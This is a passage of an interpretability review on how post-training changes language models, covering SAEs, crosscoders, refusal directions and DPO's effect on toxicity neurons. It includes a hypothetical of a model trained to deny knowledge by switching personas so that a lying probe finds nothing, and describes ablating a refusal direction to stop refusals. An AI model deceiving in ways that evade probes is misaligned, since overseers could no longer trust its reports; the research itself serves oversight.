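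## Whether post-training adds mechanisms people would not recognise

Malice, flattery and helpfulness are common subjects in human writing, so a model could have learned about them in pretraining. A mechanism that post-training adds might not match any concept people write about. For example, Labunets proposes that the refusal direction arose from the repeated first word of refusals. If so, it could control behaviour without representing anything a person would name.

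Marks and colleagues describe a subtler, hypothetical case in which a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to play Alice but switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so no character is lying, and a probe for lying might find nothing. Both characters are familiar, but the deception comes from the rule that chooses between them.

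To find a mechanism that people would not recognise, researchers have to compare a model before and after post-training without deciding in advance which concept to look for.

### Describing a chat model with the base model's features

One way to test this is to train an SAE on the base model and measure how well it reconstructs the chat model's activations. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, did this for a middle layer of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. They replaced the chat model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted ordinary text. Mistral's loss, which is lower for better predictions, was 1.70 with its own activations and 1.80 with the base SAE's reconstruction. An SAE trained on the chat model itself was only slightly better, at 1.78. Setting the activations to zero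 raised the loss to 10.37.

The losses make the match look closer than it is. The base SAE explained 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat model's own SAE. Kissane and colleagues also excluded unusually large activations, fewer than 1% of the total and mostly at start-of-text markers and line breaks, because the SAEs reconstructed them badly. The method failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, where the chat model's weights are unusually different from the base model's.

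In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of post-training from the effect of using chats instead of web pages as input. They trained SAEs on the base versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching the base models' input from web text to chats raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat models added only another 2–3%. The Qwen models showed almost no loss, probably because their pretraining text already contained many conversations.

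A gap of 2–3% is easily large enough to contain a new mechanism. Suppose the activations at some layer have a total variance of 400, and post-training adds a direction that contributes 10 units on one token in 200. Its average squared contribution is 100/200 = 0.5, or about 0.1% of the total. An SAE could miss this direction and still score well, even if that one token is the template marker where refusal is determined.

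Galichin and colleagues argue that post-training mostly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift. They looked at tokens where the base and chat activations clearly differed (cosine similarity below 0.9). On these tokens, the base SAE still captured much of what was different about the chat model. Of the features active in either model, only 10–50% were active in both.

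They then tested refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They ranked the base SAE's features by how much more active they were on harmful than on harmless requests, and rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction from the top 64. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the original when they measured activity in the chat model, and 0.34 when they measured it in the base model. The two top-64 lists shared only five features.

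Ablating the better reconstruction worked about as well as ablating the original direction. It reduced the share of harmful requests that got safe answers from nearly all to about 10%. Adding the same reconstruction made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. The reconstruction from the base model's ranking did not work well for either ablation or addition.

64 random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically reach a cosine of about 0.17, so the match is not due to chance. But a cosine of 0.51 leaves 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained. Refusals still disappeared, which suggests that the part the base features can express accounts for much of the refusal behaviour.

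Even so, an SAE describes what the activations contain, not how it got there. If an old feature starts activating on harmful requests, a change in earlier layers must be causing it, and that change could be a new mechanism. Feature drift therefore supports the view that the features are inherited, but provides little evidence about what triggers them.

### Old facts in a new format

Factual knowledge offers a simpler comparison, because it is widely accepted to come mostly from pretraining. Du and colleagues used pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". While the model processed the false statement, they replaced its activation at one layer and token with the one from the true statement, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the relevant knowledge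 is stored.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps for the base model and its two post-trained versions had correlations of about 0.98 or higher. Du and colleagues set the weaker half of the range of effects to zero before comparing the maps, which could have hidden small differences.

Du and colleagues also moved activations between models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but activations from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. They conclude that the old representations still work and that post-training also develops new ones. This pattern would appear if the post-trained model could use both old and new representations but produced partly new ones. In Gemma's refusal tests the asymmetry was reversed, with the chat model's direction working in the base model.

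Post-training can evidently add representations that the base model can't use. People would still recognise these, since they concern which country a city is in.

### How DPO made models less toxic

A new mechanism could also be hard to recognise because it has thousands of tiny parts. The evidence for this comes from work on toxic language. In a transformer, each MLP neuron $i$ adds a fixed vector $v_i$ to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activity $m_i$:

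$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i$$

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to detect toxic comments from the activations of GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They then found the neurons whose vectors were most similar to the probe. Many of these vectors made swear words and insults more likely.

Lee and colleagues used DPO to train a model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which more than halved its toxicity. After the word "Holy", for example, the trained model favoured "cow" over a swear word. Yet the vectors that promote toxic words had hardly changed, with cosine similarities above 0.99 between their values before and after training. Small weight changes throughout the network had instead shifted the activations so that the neurons that output these vectors were less active. Reactivating those neurons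 brought the toxicity back.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that this explanation accounts for only a small part of the effect. They repeated the training on GPT-2 and three newer models. Then, in each original model, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. In a second test, they did the same for every neuron that had moved the model away from toxicity. The table shows the average toxicity score in each case.

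| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | All toxicity-reducing neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. The rest comes from slight changes in neurons all over the network. Between 52% and 58% of them moved the model away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity. (The last column leaves out the neurons that pushed the other way, which helps to explain why two of its scores are lower than DPO's own.)

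Nobody would notice such a mechanism, or see what DPO had done, by reading neurons one at a time. If 5,500 of 10,000 neurons each move the activation 0.01 units away from toxicity and the other 4,500 each move it 0.01 units towards toxicity, the net change is 10 units along a direction that people easily recognise, but each neuron's effect is only a thousandth of that size.

That result may partly reflect the training data. Lee and colleagues used their toxicity probe to generate the toxic half of each pair, and Yang, Sondej and colleagues trained on the same pairs. DPO was therefore likely to work against the probe's direction in particular. Ordinary preference data mix many qualities, so the combined changes they cause might not match any one concept as well. All four models were also base models that had not been trained as assistants, so the experiments show more about what DPO can do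 to a pretrained network than about what it does after SFT.

### One set of features for two models

Anthropic researchers introduced crosscoders in 2024 to find features that a base model's SAE would miss. A crosscoder learns one set of features from both models at once. Each feature $j$ has a single activity $f_j$ for a given text, but a separate vector for each model:

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

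A feature seems to exist only in the chat model if its base vector shrinks to almost nothing. But nothing in the standard training procedure requires this. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that researchers infer which model a feature belongs to by comparing the lengths of its two vectors after training.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this inference often fails. They trained a crosscoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and 3,176 features appeared to be chat-only. Most of them were also present in the base model. The fault lay in the penalty that keeps the number of active features low, which charges each feature for its activity times the combined length of its two vectors:

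$$f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

This penalty causes two kinds of error. The first is complete shrinkage, where a concept is weaker in the base model and the penalty removes it entirely from that model's reconstruction. In a simplified example, a concept contributes $b$ units to a model's activations, and the crosscoder's reconstruction $z$ minimises $(b - z)^2 + 2z$. This gives $z = b - 1$, or zero if $b$ is below 1. A concept with 5 units in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model is then reconstructed as 4 units in the chat model and zero in the base model.

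The other error, latent decoupling, happens when the crosscoder splits a concept shared by both models into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. A single shared feature with vectors of length 1 in both models adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty for each unit of activity. The two separate features add (1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2 and reconstruct the activations just as well, so the penalty does not favour the shared version. Minder and colleagues found chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction, as this explanation predicts.

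To detect both errors, they asked how well a supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations if they rescaled it freely. For each model $m$, they computed

$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\| \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{m}(x) \big\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Calculating this ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and for its leftover error shows which of the two faults has occurred.

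They also trained a crosscoder without the penalty. It keeps only the most active features, about 100 per token on average. A split concept takes up two of those places instead of one, and nothing pushes a weak vector to zero. Most of the chat-only features in this version passed the test.

The new version may err slightly in the other direction and leave out some real chat-specific features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it is chosen over a chat-only feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried selecting features separately for each model, but this brought back the splitting without finding more features that passed the test.

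### What the chat-specific features respond to

The few features that remained are the source of the under-1% figure that Marks and colleagues cite. Most are easy to interpret. Several concern refusal and respond to different reasons for it. One is active when a user asks for harmful instructions. Another is active when a user expresses dislike of French people but not when a user asks how to build a bomb.

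Others respond to false statements by the user, jokes, missing information, or requests for an answer of a certain length. One is much more active on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?", so it responds especially to questions about the model itself. These look like an assistant's concerns, and anyone who had done a similar job would recognise them.

About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the chat template's marker tokens, which have no meaning in ordinary writing. Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations on those tokens and the base model's on all others. The output came about as close to the chat model's as it did when they added the more chat-specific half of the features. Much of the difference between the two models therefore arises at these few tokens.

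Minder and colleagues tested how much of the chat model's behaviour the crosscoder features explain. They added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the nine tokens after the first, adding all the features closed 78% of the gap between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's. Among the top 3,176 features, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap, and the less specific half closed 6%.

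Over whole answers, all the features together closed only 59% of the gap. Substituting the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of it. This reconstruction error therefore contains at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the features do, and no one has labelled its contents. If post-training adds something unfamiliar, the error is an obvious place to look for it.

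A chat-only feature may also be an old concept that the chat model uses in new contexts. Suppose both models represent apology along the same direction, but only the chat model does so when it reads a request for a weapon. Even a perfect crosscoder should have a separate chat-only feature for those requests. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell new features from old ones that are active on different texts.

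This largely reconciles their results with those of Galichin and colleagues. Both groups studied Gemma 2 2B, and both found something related to refusal that was active in the chat model but not in the base model. An SAE trained on the base model can only represent it as a mixture of existing features, while a crosscoder can represent it as a new feature. Both results would follow if post-training gave existing directions new triggers.

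### Whether inherited features are just easier to read

Researchers may find mostly features inherited from pretraining because those features are easier to interpret. Marks and colleagues raise this objection to their own evidence, and it applies to all of this evidence.

The distortion could be large. If, for example, half of the features behind a behaviour are new, and researchers can label 90% of the inherited features but only 30% of the new ones, then new features make up 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45), or 25%, of the labelled features. Post-training would seem to have contributed half as much as it did.

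Vetter and colleagues' emergent misalignment experiments allow a rough check, because most of the features that changed had no evident link to alignment. If a hidden mechanism among them were causing the misalignment, steering with randomly chosen features from those that changed should sometimes have caused it too, but it almost never did.

This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A feature for a particular token is irrelevant to alignment but not hard to read, so the comparison isn't quite between readable and unreadable features. Vetter and colleagues also steered with one feature at a time, which would miss a mechanism as dispersed as the one in the DPO experiments. The features also changed during harmful fine-tuning, not during the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

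Minder and colleagues tested this more directly by scoring how well automatically written labels predicted where each feature is active. In the original crosscoder, the features that were really chat-specific scored higher than the ones that only seemed to be. The spurious ones are often fragments of a shared concept, which may explain their lower scores. In the corrected version, the more and less chat-specific features scored about the same. So features that are new to the chat model don't seem harder to interpret, at least among those a crosscoder can find. The objection still applies to the leftover error, which has no features to score.

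### Models with more reinforcement learning

Most of these comparisons involve chat models whose training imitated or rewarded the kind of answer a helpful person might write. Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only the result, which leaves more room for methods that no person uses. Networks that started from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go this way, without human games to copy. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to develop mechanisms unrelated to personas. They add that their account didn't seem to predict behaviour any worse during 2025, when developers scaled up post-training considerably, but they didn't measure this.

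In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two versions each of Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same mathematics problems, one by SFT on worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. Using crosscoders, they found many features specific to the SFT models but few specific to the reinforcement learning models. On this evidence, reinforcement learning changes a model's features less than SFT does.

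However, Shi and colleagues used the original penalty and judged each feature by the lengths of its vectors, the combination that Minder and colleagues found unreliable, including in models trained by reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues used the same method for both kinds of training, so the contrast may still be informative. But if SFT changes the strength of old features more than reinforcement learning does, it would also produce more features that falsely appear new.

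Shi and colleagues then looked for features that help on subjects other than mathematics. They took questions from five tests that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right, and kept the features that were more active in the reinforcement learning model on all five tests. This left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Setting these features to zero made the reinforcement learning models fail 14–46% of the questions. Setting them to a high value made the base models answer 12–56% of the questions correctly.

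They conclude that the base model already had the necessary knowledge and that reinforcement learning strengthened a small set of features that use it. This resembles Ward and colleagues' finding about backtracking. The smaller gains are weak evidence, though, because most of the tests are multiple choice. A model that has chosen the wrong option out of four will be right a quarter of the time if something makes it guess again. The 4-billion-parameter base model also scored 20% on a test with five options, no better than guessing, so reinforcement learning may have partly taught it to give an answer at all.

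These are small models trained briefly on mathematics. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) includes a comparison of two more heavily trained reasoning models, GPT-OSS 20B and a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its own reasoning model. But neither model was trained from the other, so a feature found in only one could come from different pretraining data as easily as from reinforcement learning.

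Shi and colleagues' method of selecting features may be more useful here than their counts. They chose features by comparing activity in the two models, without relying on the words that activate them, and only then tested the features' effect on answers. A feature could therefore be selected even if nobody could name it. If applied to refusal or sycophancy, with a corrected crosscoder and random features as a control, the same method could find mechanisms that a search by label would miss.
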